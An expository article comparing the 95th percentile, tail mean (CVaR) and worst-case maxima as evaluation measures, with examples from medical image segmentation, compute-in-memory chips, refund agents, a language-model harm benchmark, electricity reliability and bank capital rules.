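Medical imaging is probably the field of AI that uses the 95th percentile most routinely. In segmentation, software outlines an organ or tumour on a scan, and testers compare the outline with a reference, usually drawn by an expert. In radiotherapy, an error of a centimetre in the outline can leave part of a tumour untreated or expose healthy tissue to the beam.

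To measure the error, a program places points along both outlines. It finds the distance from each point on the reference outline to the nearest point on the predicted outline, then does the same in the other direction. The two directions reveal different mistakes. If the software misses part of a tumour, some reference points are far from anything it drew, while every predicted point may lie close to the reference. If it marks a patch of healthy tissue as a second tumour, the large distances appear only among those measured from the predicted outline.

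The two sets of distances yield three common measures. The average surface distance is their mean. The maximum Hausdorff distance, named after the mathematician Felix Hausdorff, is the largest distance in either set:

HD = the larger of max(reference → prediction) and max(prediction → reference).

The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance replaces each maximum with a p95:

HD95 = the larger of p95(reference → prediction) and p95(prediction → reference).

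In *From Formulas to Protocols*, Pang and Zhao (2026) divide the calculation of segmentation measures into five stages and find that these three are calculated the same way until the distances are summarized in a statistic. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) reports that the two Hausdorff distances are the most widely used measures of outline error.

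HD95 is a percentile over the points on an outline, so an HD95 of 3 mm describes one scan of one patient. Researchers usually average the HD95 over patients, so the published figure is a mean of percentiles. In a study of 20 patients with a mean HD95 of 3 mm, one patient with an HD95 of 30 mm could account for half of that mean. Even in a large study, a mean of 3 mm guarantees little more than that at least 95% of patients have an HD95 below 60 mm, twenty times the mean.

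Suppose the reference outline of a tumour has 1,000 points. The predicted outline is 1 mm away from 990 of them and 60 mm away from the other ten, and every point on the predicted outline is within 1 mm of the reference outline. The mean of the 1,000 distances from the reference points is (990 + 600)/1,000 = 1.59 mm. The HD95 is 1 mm, because the 950th-smallest of these distances is 1 mm, and the maximum Hausdorff distance is 60 mm.

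The ten points may be a stray mark that the expert left far from the tumour by accidentally touching the screen, in which case the software is right and the reference is wrong. They may instead be a small second tumour that the software missed, which radiotherapy planned from the software's outline would leave untreated. The HD95 is 1 mm in both cases, and it would still be 1 mm if the ten points were 600 mm away or if there were 50 of them.

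A tumour large enough to matter can fit within that allowance. If two tumours are spheres with radii of 30 mm and 5 mm, the smaller makes up only 2.7% of their combined surface. Software that missed it entirely could still have an excellent HD95. HD95 would reflect the miss only if the smaller tumour had a radius of about 7 mm or more, which would put it above 5% of the combined surface.

The maximum doesn't distinguish a stray mark from a missed tumour either, since it is 60 mm in both cases. But unlike an HD95 of 1 mm, a maximum that large gives somebody a reason to look at the scan.

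### Choosing between the measures

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) offers the most widely supported guidance on this choice. A consortium of 73 experts developed it through workshops and repeated surveys. They recommend starting from the medical purpose. For example, radiotherapy needs exact outlines, but the position of each cell's centre may matter more when tracking cells under a microscope.

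For most segmentation tasks, they advise combining a measure of how much area or volume the two outlines share with a measure of the distance between the outlines. If the reference outlines are imprecise, their default is the normalized surface distance, the share of both outlines that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other, often 1 to 3 mm. It is therefore a success rate in which each case is a piece of outline. Otherwise, the user decides whether to count errors equally or according to their distance. For users who choose distance, the maximum Hausdorff distance is suitable when isolated distant points matter, though one wrongly marked pixel in the reference can make it useless. The percentile version is suitable when such points should not count.

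This advice is sensible when the outliers are known to be noise. But nobody can tell whether the ten points in the example are noise without examining the scan, and a large dataset will probably contain both stray marks and missed tumours. Reporting both Hausdorff distances would at least show which scans need to be checked again.

Counting missed tumours separately would help more. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of software that finds nearly all the diseased volume in a scan but misses several small lesions. Its sensitivity is almost perfect when measured by volume but lower when measured by lesion. If the clinical task is to find every tumour, the assessment should count tumours, and a percentile of outline points cannot replace that count.

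Organizers of image-analysis competitions don't always think through their choice of measures. When the same researchers asked them to justify it, the organizers of 24% of 138 competitions held between 2018 and 2022 cited common practice.

### One percentile, four formulas

Two teams that both report HD95 may have calculated different quantities. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2025), in *MeshMetrics*, say they began working on the subject when two free programs gave them considerably different values for the same pair of outlines. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined 11 such tools. Eight of them calculate an HD95, and between them they use four different formulas.

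This invented example shows how much the formulas' results can differ. Each outline has 1,000 points. From the reference to the prediction, 920 distances are 1 mm and 80 are 40 mm. From the prediction to the reference, all 1,000 are 1 mm. The 80 distant points are closely spaced, so they cover only 4% of the reference outline.

| How the tool calculates HD95 | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the p95 of each set by counting points, then the larger | Metrics Reloaded, MONAI | 40 mm |
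| Takes the p95 of each set by share of the outline, then the larger | Google DeepMind, pymia | 1 mm |
| Puts both sets together and takes one p95 | MedPy, seg-metrics, EvaluateSegmentation | 1 mm |
| Takes the p95 of each set, then their average | Plastimatch | 20.5 mm |

Taking the larger of the two percentiles follows the original definition, which Daniel Huttenlocher and colleagues published in 1993. Tools that follow this definition still differ in what they take 95% of. Counting points is accurate only if the points are evenly spaced along the outline, which they generally are not on the grid of a digital image. Podobnik and Vrtovec therefore define the HD95 as the smallest distance within which at least 95% of the outline's length or area lies. The tools also find the outline in different ways.

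To see how much the tools' HD95 values differ in practice, the researchers ran every tool on two sets of images. One contained 80 pairs of tumour outlines in mammograms, with one outline in each pair drawn by an expert and the other by software. The other set contained 1,559 pairs of three-dimensional outlines of organs in the head and neck, drawn by two experts. They used Google DeepMind's tool as the reference because they had found no major flaw in it. The table shows how each tool's HD95 differs from the reference for images with a pixel size of 1 mm. A negative difference means that the tool makes the segmentation look better than the reference does.

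| Tool | Mammograms: mean difference | Mammograms: lowest | Head and neck: mean difference | Head and neck: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics Reloaded, MONAI | −2.8 mm | −84.8 mm | +0.2 mm | −4.4 mm |
| pymia | −14.4 mm | −118 mm | 0 mm | 0 mm |
| MedPy | −8.6 mm | −116 mm | −0.7 mm | −17.3 mm |
| seg-metrics | −10.4 mm | −117 mm | −1.1 mm | −19.2 mm |
| EvaluateSegmentation | −1.5 mm | −73.4 mm | +3.0 mm | −0.1 mm |
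| Plastimatch | −36.7 mm | −106 mm | −1.8 mm | −115 mm |

Most of the differences between pairs of tools were statistically significant, so a researcher could report a significant improvement on the same outlines just by switching tools. Knowing the formula is also not enough to predict a tool's results. In three dimensions, pymia reuses Google DeepMind's code and agrees with it exactly, but in two dimensions its results were 14.4 mm lower on average.

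In this comparison, the maximum Hausdorff distance varied far less between tools than the p95 did. At the same pixel size, every tool's average maximum was within 0.04 mm of the reference, because the largest distance doesn't depend on how a program counts or weights the others. However, the p95 varies less than the maximum when the cases change.

These differences depend on the choice of reference tool. Podobnik and Vrtovec later checked that choice with a more exact program that represents each outline as a continuous surface instead of separate points. On the mammograms, the average HD95 from Google DeepMind's tool was within 0.1 mm of the new result, although one case was 6.7 mm too low. The largest underestimate by the Metrics Reloaded software was 84.8 mm. Podobnik and Vrtovec wrote the new program themselves, so an independent check would be useful, but its method follows the definition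 more closely than counting points does.

The tools also differ in how they handle an empty outline. If the software finds no tumour where the expert drew one, there is no distance to measure. The most consistent convention is to treat the distance as infinite. Several tools instead return an error or "not a number", and a researcher who then averages over the remaining patients drops the worst failures from the results. Seg-metrics returned a maximum Hausdorff distance of 0, the score for a perfect match, when one outline was empty.

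Podobnik and Vrtovec recommend that researchers report the name and version of their tool, check the pixel size and handle empty outlines themselves. The same precautions make sense for a p95 of any other defect. A hospital comparing two products would be safer running one program on both sets of outlines than relying on the vendors' published figures.

### Chips that differ from one another

Percentiles can also describe variation between devices. Analog compute-in-memory chips store a neural network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as electrical conductances and calculate inside the memory. This saves energy, but a chip can't set each conductance exactly, and conductances can drift afterwards. The same network therefore has slightly different weights, and a different accuracy, on every chip.

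Qin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Small Variations Become Big Failures*, judge such chips by their k-th percentile performance, the accuracy that only the worst k% of devices fall below. They focus on small values such as k = 1. If the defect is a device's error rate, k = 1 corresponds to the 99th percentile of defects across devices.

The researchers chose the 1% cut-off as a compromise between the average and the worst case. Average accuracy can look good even when some combinations of small deviations ruin the network. When the researchers used an optimization method to search for the most damaging combination within realistic limits, the error rate approached 100%. None of 100,000 random simulations came close to that rate. But such a combination is a poor target for engineers because it may be so rare that no manufactured chip ever has it. The 1% cut-off is much easier to estimate,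 since about 1,000 of 100,000 simulated chips lie beyond it.

Qin and colleagues use k-th percentile performance as a training target. Their method adds random noise to the weights during training, with a cap on the noise's upper values, so the network learns to tolerate variation. They report that it improved k-th percentile performance across models and levels of variation without extra hardware. They also found that techniques that raise average accuracy can do surprisingly little for the worst case, so a team can't assume that improving one measure will improve another.

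For a manufacturer that sells a million chips, k = 1 leaves 10,000 below the stated accuracy. The owner of one of these chips gets the poor accuracy on every request. The manufacturer can test each chip before sale and discard the bad ones, which a software company usually can't do, and the percentile helps it predict how many it will discard. Drift after the sale could still push other chips below the stated accuracy.

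### Errors beyond the cut-off

The main objection to the p95 is that a developer can improve it while making the tail worse. Suppose the first version of a refund agent is wrong by $1 on 940 refunds in 1,000 and by $20 on the other 60. Its p95 is $20. The second version is wrong by $1 on 960 refunds and by $200 on the other 40. Its p95 is $1, although its total error is more than four times as large. A company that requires a p95 of $10 or less would reject the first version and deploy the second.

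Tuning a system to lower its p95 gives a team no reason to reduce errors that will remain among the worst 5%, or to keep them from growing. The easiest way to meet the target may be to give up on the hardest cases and work on those just above the limit. If the hardest cases all come from one group, such as patients with a rare type of tumour, that group can get much worse results without any change in the p95, even if nobody intends it.

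A company can report more than one percentile. The refund agent's 99th percentile rises from $20 to $200 between the two versions, so a company that looked at both the 95th and 99th percentiles would notice the problem. But no percentile reflects the size of errors above its cut-off. System C makes one error of $1,001 in 1,000 refunds, and even its 99.9th percentile is $1.

A fuller report would include the whole cumulative curve, as Pernot and Savin recommend, and the individual errors in machine-readable form. Readers could then find the percentile they care about, or the failure rate at their own limit. If one system's curve is at least as high as another's at every defect size, the system is at least as good by every percentile and by the mean. When the curves cross, as they did for the learned chemistry model and MP2, the reader has to decide which errors matter more. The far end of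 the curve needs confidence bounds because it is estimated from very few cases.

A company can turn the curve into a rule by setting limits at several points. It might require that no more than 5% of refunds be wrong by over $10, no more than 1% by over $50 and no more than 0.1% by over $500. The second version of the refund agent would fail this rule, because 4% of its errors exceed $50. System A would fail at $10, while B would pass easily and C would only just pass. But C would still pass if its one large error were $1 million, because the limits restrict how many errors exceed a given size, not how large those errors are.

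## The mean of the worst cases

The tail mean rises when the largest errors grow, unlike the 95th percentile (p95). When the refund agent's second version replaced 60 errors of $20 with 40 errors of $200, its p95 fell from $20 to $1, but the average error on its worst 50 refunds rose from $20 to $160.20. If system C's one large error were $1 million instead of $1,001, its p95 would still be $1, but its tail mean would rise from $21 to about $20,001.

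### Ties and rounding

The tail mean counts only as many of the cases tied at the p95 as it needs to reach 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, write it as a weighted average:

tail mean = w × p95 + (1 − w) × (average of all defects larger than p95),

where w = (F(p95) − 0.95) / 0.05.

The weight w is the fraction of the tail made up of cases tied at the p95. In system B, w is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the tail mean is 0.2 × $1 + 0.8 × $26 = $21. If no defect is larger than the p95, as in system A, the tail mean equals the p95.

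A program that leaves out the first term and averages only the defects above the p95 returns $26 for B and $1,001 for C. Three programs could therefore report $2 (the tail conditional expectation), $21 (the exact value) and $1,001 for system C, all under the name CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that the exact value is never below the first of these measures or above the third.

Small tests add a rounding problem. The worst 5% of 26 tasks is 1.3 tasks. If the two largest errors are $100 and $10, the exact tail mean is (100 + 0.3 × 10)/1.3, or about $79. A common shortcut rounds 1.3 up to two tasks and gives $55.

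### A formula for minimizing the tail mean

Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that nobody needs to know the p95 in advance to calculate the tail mean:

tail mean = the smallest value, over all v, of [ v + 20 × mean of max(d − v, 0) ].

Here d is the defect on a case, and max(d − v, 0) is the part of it above v. To read the formula, suppose a company sets aside v dollars per refund to cover errors, and each dollar of error beyond v costs it $20 because it has to find the money at short notice. Raising v by $1 costs $1 on every refund and saves $20 on each refund whose error still exceeds v. This lowers the average cost as long as more than 5% of refunds have errors above v. The cheapest v is therefore the p95, and the average cost with that v is the tail mean. For system B, the average cost per refund is $40 if the company sets aside nothing, $21 if it sets aside $1, and $26 if it sets aside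 $26.

The formula is most useful for reducing the tail mean, not just reporting it. An engineer can adjust v and the system's settings at the same time. If each defect is a convex function of the settings (roughly, one with a single valley), the whole problem is also convex and standard software can solve it. Rockafellar and Uryasev noted in 2002 that no efficient method existed for minimizing a percentile when there are many variables.

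Neural networks don't have this convenient shape, but the formula still helps. For a fixed v, it turns the tail mean into an ordinary average over cases, so training can process a few cases at a time. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula this way, and also points out that training this way can make a model state misleading probabilities. Suppose one outcome has a true probability of 80% and the other 20%, and the defect is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A model trained on the mean does best by stating 80% for the likely outcome. If only losses above 0.5 count, it does best by stating about 61%. The loss on the likely outcome is then exactly 0.5, which doesn't count, and the model can give the remaining 39% to the unlikely outcome to reduce the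 larger loss there.

The tail mean can also be defined as the highest mean defect that could result from a change in the mix of cases, provided that no case becomes more than 20 times as common as it was in the test. I think deployers will find this definition more helpful than the formula. It means that any group making up at least 5% of the cases has a mean defect no higher than the tail mean. The p95 gives no such guarantee, because patients with a rare type of tumour can do much worse without changing the p95.

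The assurance doesn't extend to smaller groups or to kinds of cases absent from the test. It also requires knowing the true distribution, and Löhr and colleagues stress that estimates are least reliable in the tail. Their method considers every distribution plausible given the training data and chooses the prediction that performs best under the worst of them. They report that it avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss of average performance.

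### What makes a risk measure coherent

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet, and called a measure that meets them coherent. Restated for defects, with ρ(X) as the risk number for a defect X, the conditions are:

1. Monotonicity: if X is never larger than Y, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
2. Translation invariance: adding a fixed amount c to every defect adds c to the risk, so ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c.
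3. Positive homogeneity: ρ(aX) = a × ρ(X) for any positive a, so switching from dollars to cents multiplies the risk by 100.
4. Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The mean, the tail mean and the worst case meet all four. The p95 meets the first three and fails the fourth.

Subadditivity matters when different people are responsible for different parts of a system. When two parts are combined, the worst outcome is that their bad cases coincide and the losses add up. Otherwise, one part's good cases offset some of the other's bad ones. Under a subadditive measure, the combined risk is never more than the sum of the separate risks, so a manager can give each team a limit and know that if every team stays within its own, the total risk is within the sum of the limits.

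The tail mean of a combined system can't exceed the sum of its two parts' tail means. The combined tail mean is the sum of the parts' average losses over the system's worst 5% of cases, and neither part's average over those cases can exceed its average over its own worst 5%.

The p95 of a system's total loss can exceed the sum of its components' p95s. Suppose two independent components each cause a loss of 100 with a probability of 4%, and otherwise no loss. Each has a p95 of 0, because 96% of its cases have no loss. The probability that neither causes a loss is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, which is less than 95%, so the p95 of their total loss is 100.

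The tail mean of each component is 80, since the loss is 100 in four fifths of its worst 5% of cases. For the sum, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% of cases in which both fail and 4.84% in which one fails, so the tail mean is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100)/0.05 = 103.2. This is well below 160, the total of the two separate tail means. In the last column of the table, the only change is that the two components always fail together.

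| | One component | Two, independent | Two, always failing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 100 | 4% | 7.68% | 0% |
| Chance of losing 200 | 0% | 0.16% | 4% |
| Mean | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| p95 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Tail mean | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

A company choosing by p95 would prefer the components that always fail together, although they are 25 times as likely to cause a loss of 200. A company choosing by the tail mean would prefer the other arrangement. The mean is the same for both.

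### AI systems with several parts

Many AI products chain several models or steps. For example, one model might read a customer's request, another look up the order, a third work out the refund and a fourth send it. Suppose a chain has ten steps, and each independently causes a $100 loss on 4% of requests. The team responsible for each step can truthfully report a p95 loss of $0. But at least one step fails in about a third of requests, and the p95 loss for the whole chain is $200.

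Each team's tail mean is $80, so the tail mean of the ten-step chain is at most $800. This bound holds however the failures are related, which is useful because models that share a base model or training data tend to fail together, and few companies know how strongly. But the bound can be very loose. If the steps are independent, the chain's tail mean is only about $213, and a company that rejected the chain because of the $800 figure would be greatly overestimating its risk.

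The bound also assumes that the system's loss is the sum of its components' losses, which is often false for models in a chain. Suppose the first model misreads $50 as $500, and the last model treats any refund above $400 as a sign of a premium customer and waives the identity check. Neither model's own test would measure the resulting harm. Conversely, a checking step may catch and cancel an earlier error. Component tests can show that a part is too risky to use, but supporting a claim about the whole system requires testing the components together.

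Economists have raised a similar objection to subadditivity in banking. Rau-Bredow (2019), in *Bigger Is Not Always Safer*, argues that bank mergers can create extra risk. One of two separate banks can fail without using up the other's money, but a merger removes that barrier. *Can a Coherent Risk Measure Be Too Subadditive?* argues that if regulators let the merged company hold smaller reserves than its two parts held in total, the risk of losses exceeding reserves can rise. It proposes an extra condition to prevent this and finds that value at risk can meet it at the lowest cost.

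Both arguments concern what else changes when two things are joined, so the arithmetic still holds for a plain sum of losses. For AI systems, the equivalent change is a shared permission or shared memory, which lets a failure in one agent affect work that the agent previously couldn't reach.

### Ranking language models by social harm

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses the tail mean as its main measure for comparing language models. It tests 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored each response with its source hidden. Two of these judges were also among the models tested.

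The judges rated four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information. Abhishek and colleagues put each rating on a scale from 0 to 1, combine the judges' ratings, giving extra weight to the most severe, and add up −ln(1 − h) over the four combined ratings h. A response rated 0.5 on all four gets a risk of 2.8, and one rated 0.9 for bias and 0 for the rest gets 2.3. The tail mean is the average of this risk over the worst 5% of prompts (about 45). The last column of the table gives the result when only the highest of the four ratings is used for each response.

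| Model | Mean risk | Tail mean of risk | Tail mean of highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.157 | 1.69 | 0.438 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 0.701 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 0.749 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 0.752 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4o | 0.747 | 4.52 | 0.812 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 0.864 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 0.856 |
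| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 0.918 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 0.918 |

The results of Abhishek and colleagues give only weak support to their conclusion that averages hide the differences that matter most. Ranking the models by tail mean instead of by mean reverses only one of the 55 pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the uncertainty intervals of those two overlap on both measures. The paper gives gpt-oss-120b against DeepSeek Chat as an example of a decision that flips, but the two models rank seventh and eighth in the same order on both measures. A company would accept the same five models whether it required a tail mean of 4 or less or a mean of 0.6 or less.

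Other choices made more difference. Leaving out the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed three pairs. Using only the highest rating reversed four pairs, counting the pair of Llama models, whose figures differ by less than the table shows.

The tail mean was more useful for diagnosis. Since the risk is a sum of four kinds of harm, its average over the worst prompts splits exactly into a part for each. Bias accounted for 43.5% of the tail mean for Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable information was the largest part for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 32.7%. A developer could use those figures to decide what to fix first.

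The study has other limits. A model that refuses to answer can score as safe, each model answered each prompt only once, and the models are several generations behind those of late 2026. The result might also differ on tasks where failures are rarer and more extreme.

### Electricity shortages

Electricity planners face a clearer case of rare, clustered failures. Australia's reliability standard limits expected unserved energy, the average amount of electricity that customers want but the grid can't supply. Boland, Fresacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measures of Reliability Risk for the Australian Energy Sector* that this mean no longer suits a grid with a lot of wind and solar power. The weather can cut the output of many wind and solar farms at once, so shortages may be rare but severe.

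Their framework separates three choices that are usually hidden in a single number. The planner first decides how to count each moment, for example whether spare power at noon can offset an evening shortage because batteries can store it. The planner then decides whether to summarize a period by its total shortage, its largest shortage, its hours without power or its number of outages. Finally, the planner summarizes many simulated futures with a mean, a tail mean or some other statistic. The current standard and a proposed tail-mean standard differ only in this last choice. A team testing AI agents makes the same three choices when it scores a step, a session and a collection of sessions.

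The study illustrates the measures with 68 simulated series for New South Wales, each covering July 2025 to June 2028 in half-hour steps. The mean shortage was 706 megawatt-hours and the median 504. The 99th percentile was 2,731 and the mean of the worst 1% was 3,079.

The tail mean is more than four times the mean, so it shows a danger that the mean does not. But it is only 13% above the 99th percentile, so the simulated shortages beyond that percentile were, on average, not much worse than it. That may be reassuring, or it may reflect the limits of the simulations, which draw on 11 past years of weather and would not include a windless spell worse than any in those years. The worst 1% may also come from very few separate outages.

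According to Boland and colleagues, people find the tail mean hard to understand, and it doesn't describe the shape of the tail or its extremes. It also doesn't describe how customers experience a shortage. In the simulations, 2% of outages lasted longer than ten hours, which might matter more to a household than any total in megawatt-hours. One option the researchers describe is to set limits on several measures together, such as the mean and the tail mean.

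### Why bank regulators changed their measure

The best-known official use of the tail mean is in banking. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international minimum standards for bank capital, the money banks must have available to absorb losses. The capital required for trading losses used to depend on a 99% value at risk. In January 2016 the Committee replaced this measure with a 97.5% expected shortfall, the average of the worst 2.5% of losses.

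Its main reason was that value at risk doesn't measure the size of losses beyond the percentile. Under the old rule, a trader could take a position that nearly always made a small profit but had a less than 1% chance of a huge loss, and the bank's required capital would hardly change.

The Committee lowered the level from 99% to 97.5% to keep the new measure broadly in line with the old one. For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, the 99% value at risk is 2.33 standard deviations and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. The two differ more when large losses are more common. If the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/x², for instance, the expected shortfall is 26% higher than the value at risk. The Committee also expected the lower level to give results that were more stable and less sensitive to extreme observations, because more data lie in the worst 2.5% than in the worst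 1%.

Switching from the 99th percentile to the 97.5% tail mean would change the figure for only one of the three refund agents. System A stays at $11 and system B at $26, while system C goes from $1 to $41.

### Single cases, hidden maxima and severity scales

The most practical objection to the tail mean is that one case can dominate it, as System C also shows. If C makes its $1,001 error on a random one in a thousand refunds, a test of 1,000 refunds has a 37% chance of containing no such errors, and the measured tail mean is then $1. The test also has a 37% chance of containing one, which gives $21, and an 18% chance of containing two, which gives $41. Whether the company accepts the agent could therefore depend on how many of these errors happened to be in the test.

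It is better to report how much of the tail mean comes from the largest case, along with a confidence bound, than to remove the outlier. Removing it would make the estimate steadier but would hide the error that the company most needs to know about. Limiting the agent's authority also makes the estimate steadier, and it limits the company's losses. If no refund can be wrong by more than $500, one case in 1,000 can add at most $10 to the tail mean.

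A second objection is that tail means can be equal even when the maxima are very different. B and C both have a tail mean of $21, but B's largest error is $26 and C's is $1,001. Averaging over only the worst 1% of cases separates them, with a tail mean of $26 for B and $101 for C. A company that reports the tail mean at two levels will therefore notice the difference, although the estimate for the smaller share is less certain because it uses fewer cases.

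The tail mean also needs a scale on which sums make sense. Dollars and minutes usually qualify. SHARP's judges rate severity from 1 to 10, and averaging those ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10, which nobody has shown. Stretching the top of the scale can change which system has the lower tail mean, but it leaves the same case at the p95 because a percentile depends only on the order of the cases.

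If a team can't agree on a scale, failure rates at several severity levels are easier to defend than a tail mean. Calculating a tail mean from pass-or-fail results is pointless, because the mean is 20 times the failure rate until that rate reaches 5%, and 1 after that.

### Scoring a forecast of the tail mean

A further objection is that forecasts of the tail mean are harder to score. Suppose two vendors each forecast the errors their agents will make next month, and the customer wants a penalty that rewards an honest forecast. Squared error works for a mean, because a forecaster who states the true mean has the lowest expected penalty. For a p95, the customer can charge 95 cents for each dollar by which an actual error exceeds the forecast and 5 cents for each dollar by which it falls short. In 2011 the statistician Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such penalty exists for the tail mean alone.

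The refund agents illustrate why. System B has a tail mean of $21. A hypothetical system D that is wrong by exactly $21 on every refund has the same tail mean. If a suitable penalty existed, $21 would be the best forecast for each system. If each system handled half of 2,000 refunds, the expected penalty for the mixture would be the average of the two separate penalties, so $21 would have to be the best forecast for the mixture too. But $21 would be the wrong forecast, because the worst 100 refunds would be B's 40 errors of $26 and 60 of D's errors of $21, which average $23.

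Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that a penalty can still reward honesty if the forecaster states the p95 and the tail mean together. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula makes this plausible, because once v is fixed at the p95, the tail mean is the ordinary mean of v + 20 × max(d − v, 0), and means are easy to score. The customer should therefore ask both vendors for both numbers.

The objection matters less when a company measures the tail mean in a finished test, because the defects are known and there is no forecast to score. Banks do forecast their losses, and the Basel Committee kept value at risk for checking those forecasts. Supervisors count the days on which a bank's loss exceeded the percentile its model predicted.

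## The maximum and the worst case

Some harms are so large that a deployer wants a limit on every case. A company might absorb thousands of small refund errors but not one error of $1 million. To find out how large an error can get, it could check the largest one in its test, ask testers to look for larger ones, or try to prove that no error can exceed some amount. People call all three results "the maximum", although they support different claims.

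### Observed, searched and proved maxima

The maximum observed in a test on randomly chosen cases shows that a defect of that size can happen, but it isn't an upper limit. Someone should also check the case that produced the maximum, because the error may be in the reference answer. For example, stray marks in the reference can inflate the maximum Hausdorff distance.

The searched maximum is the largest defect that testers find by repeatedly changing the input and keeping the changes that make the result worse. This can reveal failures that random testing misses, as it did for the chips that Qin and colleagues simulated. However, the share of failures among the searched cases isn't a failure rate, because the testers were looking for failures. Even if they find none, more skilled testers might still find some.

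A proved limit is a size that no defect can exceed under stated conditions. The worst case therefore lies between two numbers:

largest defect found, by testing or searching ≤ worst case ≤ proved limit.

Suppose a refund agent overpays by at most $26 in a random test, but testers who spend a week trying to trick it get it to overpay by $340. If the payment software blocks every refund above $500, the worst overpayment on one refund is between $340 and $500. A company that can bear a $500 loss doesn't need to search for a worse case. The $500 limit is easy to prove because it depends on a simple check outside the model. It applies to each refund separately, so the agent could still overpay the same customer ten times.

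Proving something about the model itself is much harder, but researchers can do it for small networks. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) studied a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Mathematical checking had established that, of the 500 properties the network should satisfy, 172 could fail and 328 could not. They tested each property on 10 billion random inputs and found no failures for eight of the 172, so a company that relied on random testing would have concluded that those eight properties always hold.

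### Why larger tests find larger maxima

Adding cases to a test can raise the observed maximum but never lower it. How fast it rises depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose defects follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10, and sort the n results from smallest to largest. The smallest averages $10/n. The gap to the next result averages $10/(n − 1), and so on up to the last gap, which averages $10. Adding up the gaps gives

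expected maximum = mean × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

The sum in brackets is about 5.2 for 100 cases and 9.8 for 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the size of the test adds about 2.3 times the mean.

With a heavier tail, the maximum grows much faster. If the chance of a defect larger than x is 1/x² for every x above 1, the expected maximum grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. If defect sizes are spread evenly between zero and a fixed limit, the expected maximum hardly grows, because the largest defect in even a small test is usually close to the limit.

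| Expected maximum as a multiple of the mean | 100 cases | 1,000 cases | 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread up to a fixed limit | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exponential | 5.2 | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Heavy tail (1/x²) | 8.9 | 28 | 89 |

Maxima from tests of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Suppose two vendors sell the same agent, whose errors are exponentially distributed with a mean of $10. One vendor tests 100 cases and can expect a maximum of about $52, while the other tests 10,000 and can expect about $98. If the customer accepts only agents with no observed error above $60, the vendor that tested more is at a disadvantage, because the agent has a 78% chance of passing the small test and almost no chance of passing the large one. A customer who has all the results can correct for the difference in test size by drawing many random samples of 100 cases from the larger test and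 averaging their maxima.

Even tests of equal size give unstable maxima. *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis* (Pál and Makai, 2013) proves that a second test of the same size has a 50% chance of producing a larger maximum than the first. The proof assumes only that the cases are independent and that no two defects are exactly equal. The largest defect in the two tests combined is then equally likely to be in either test, whatever the shape of the distribution.

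To show the effect, they simulated 1,000 tests of 59 cases each, all from the same skewed distribution. The 1,000 maxima ranged from 22 to 132. They chose 59 because a common method in the safety analysis of devices such as nuclear reactors uses the maximum of 59 computer runs as a tolerance limit. They object that engineers often treat that maximum as a fixed property of the device. They would rather count how many runs stay within a set safety limit.

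The symmetry argument also applies after the test. If a company tests n cases and then handles m more under the same conditions, the chance that at least one new case exceeds the test's maximum is m/(n + m). If it tests 1,000 refunds and then processes a million, that chance is 99.9%. The company should expect a larger error than any it saw in testing, unless many errors share the largest possible size. Predicting how much larger requires assumptions about the tail.

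Guarantees that cover many inputs at once also weaken as the number of inputs grows. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) bounds the chance that random changes to the input shift part of a model's output by more than a tolerance ε on any of m inputs. To keep that chance below φ, the proof requires

ε = C + √(V × m / φ),

where C limits the average shift and V limits its variance. Covering 100 times as many inputs makes the second term ten times as large. The bound is cautious because it has to hold for every distribution with that variance, including heavy-tailed ones.

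### The case for judging by the worst case

The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines machine learning in physical systems such as cars, medical robots and power grids. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the report's committee, says in Frueh (2025), *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine-learning researchers have mostly worked on average accuracy. He says safety engineers worry about worst-case accuracy, especially where a machine could hit a pedestrian or a worker.

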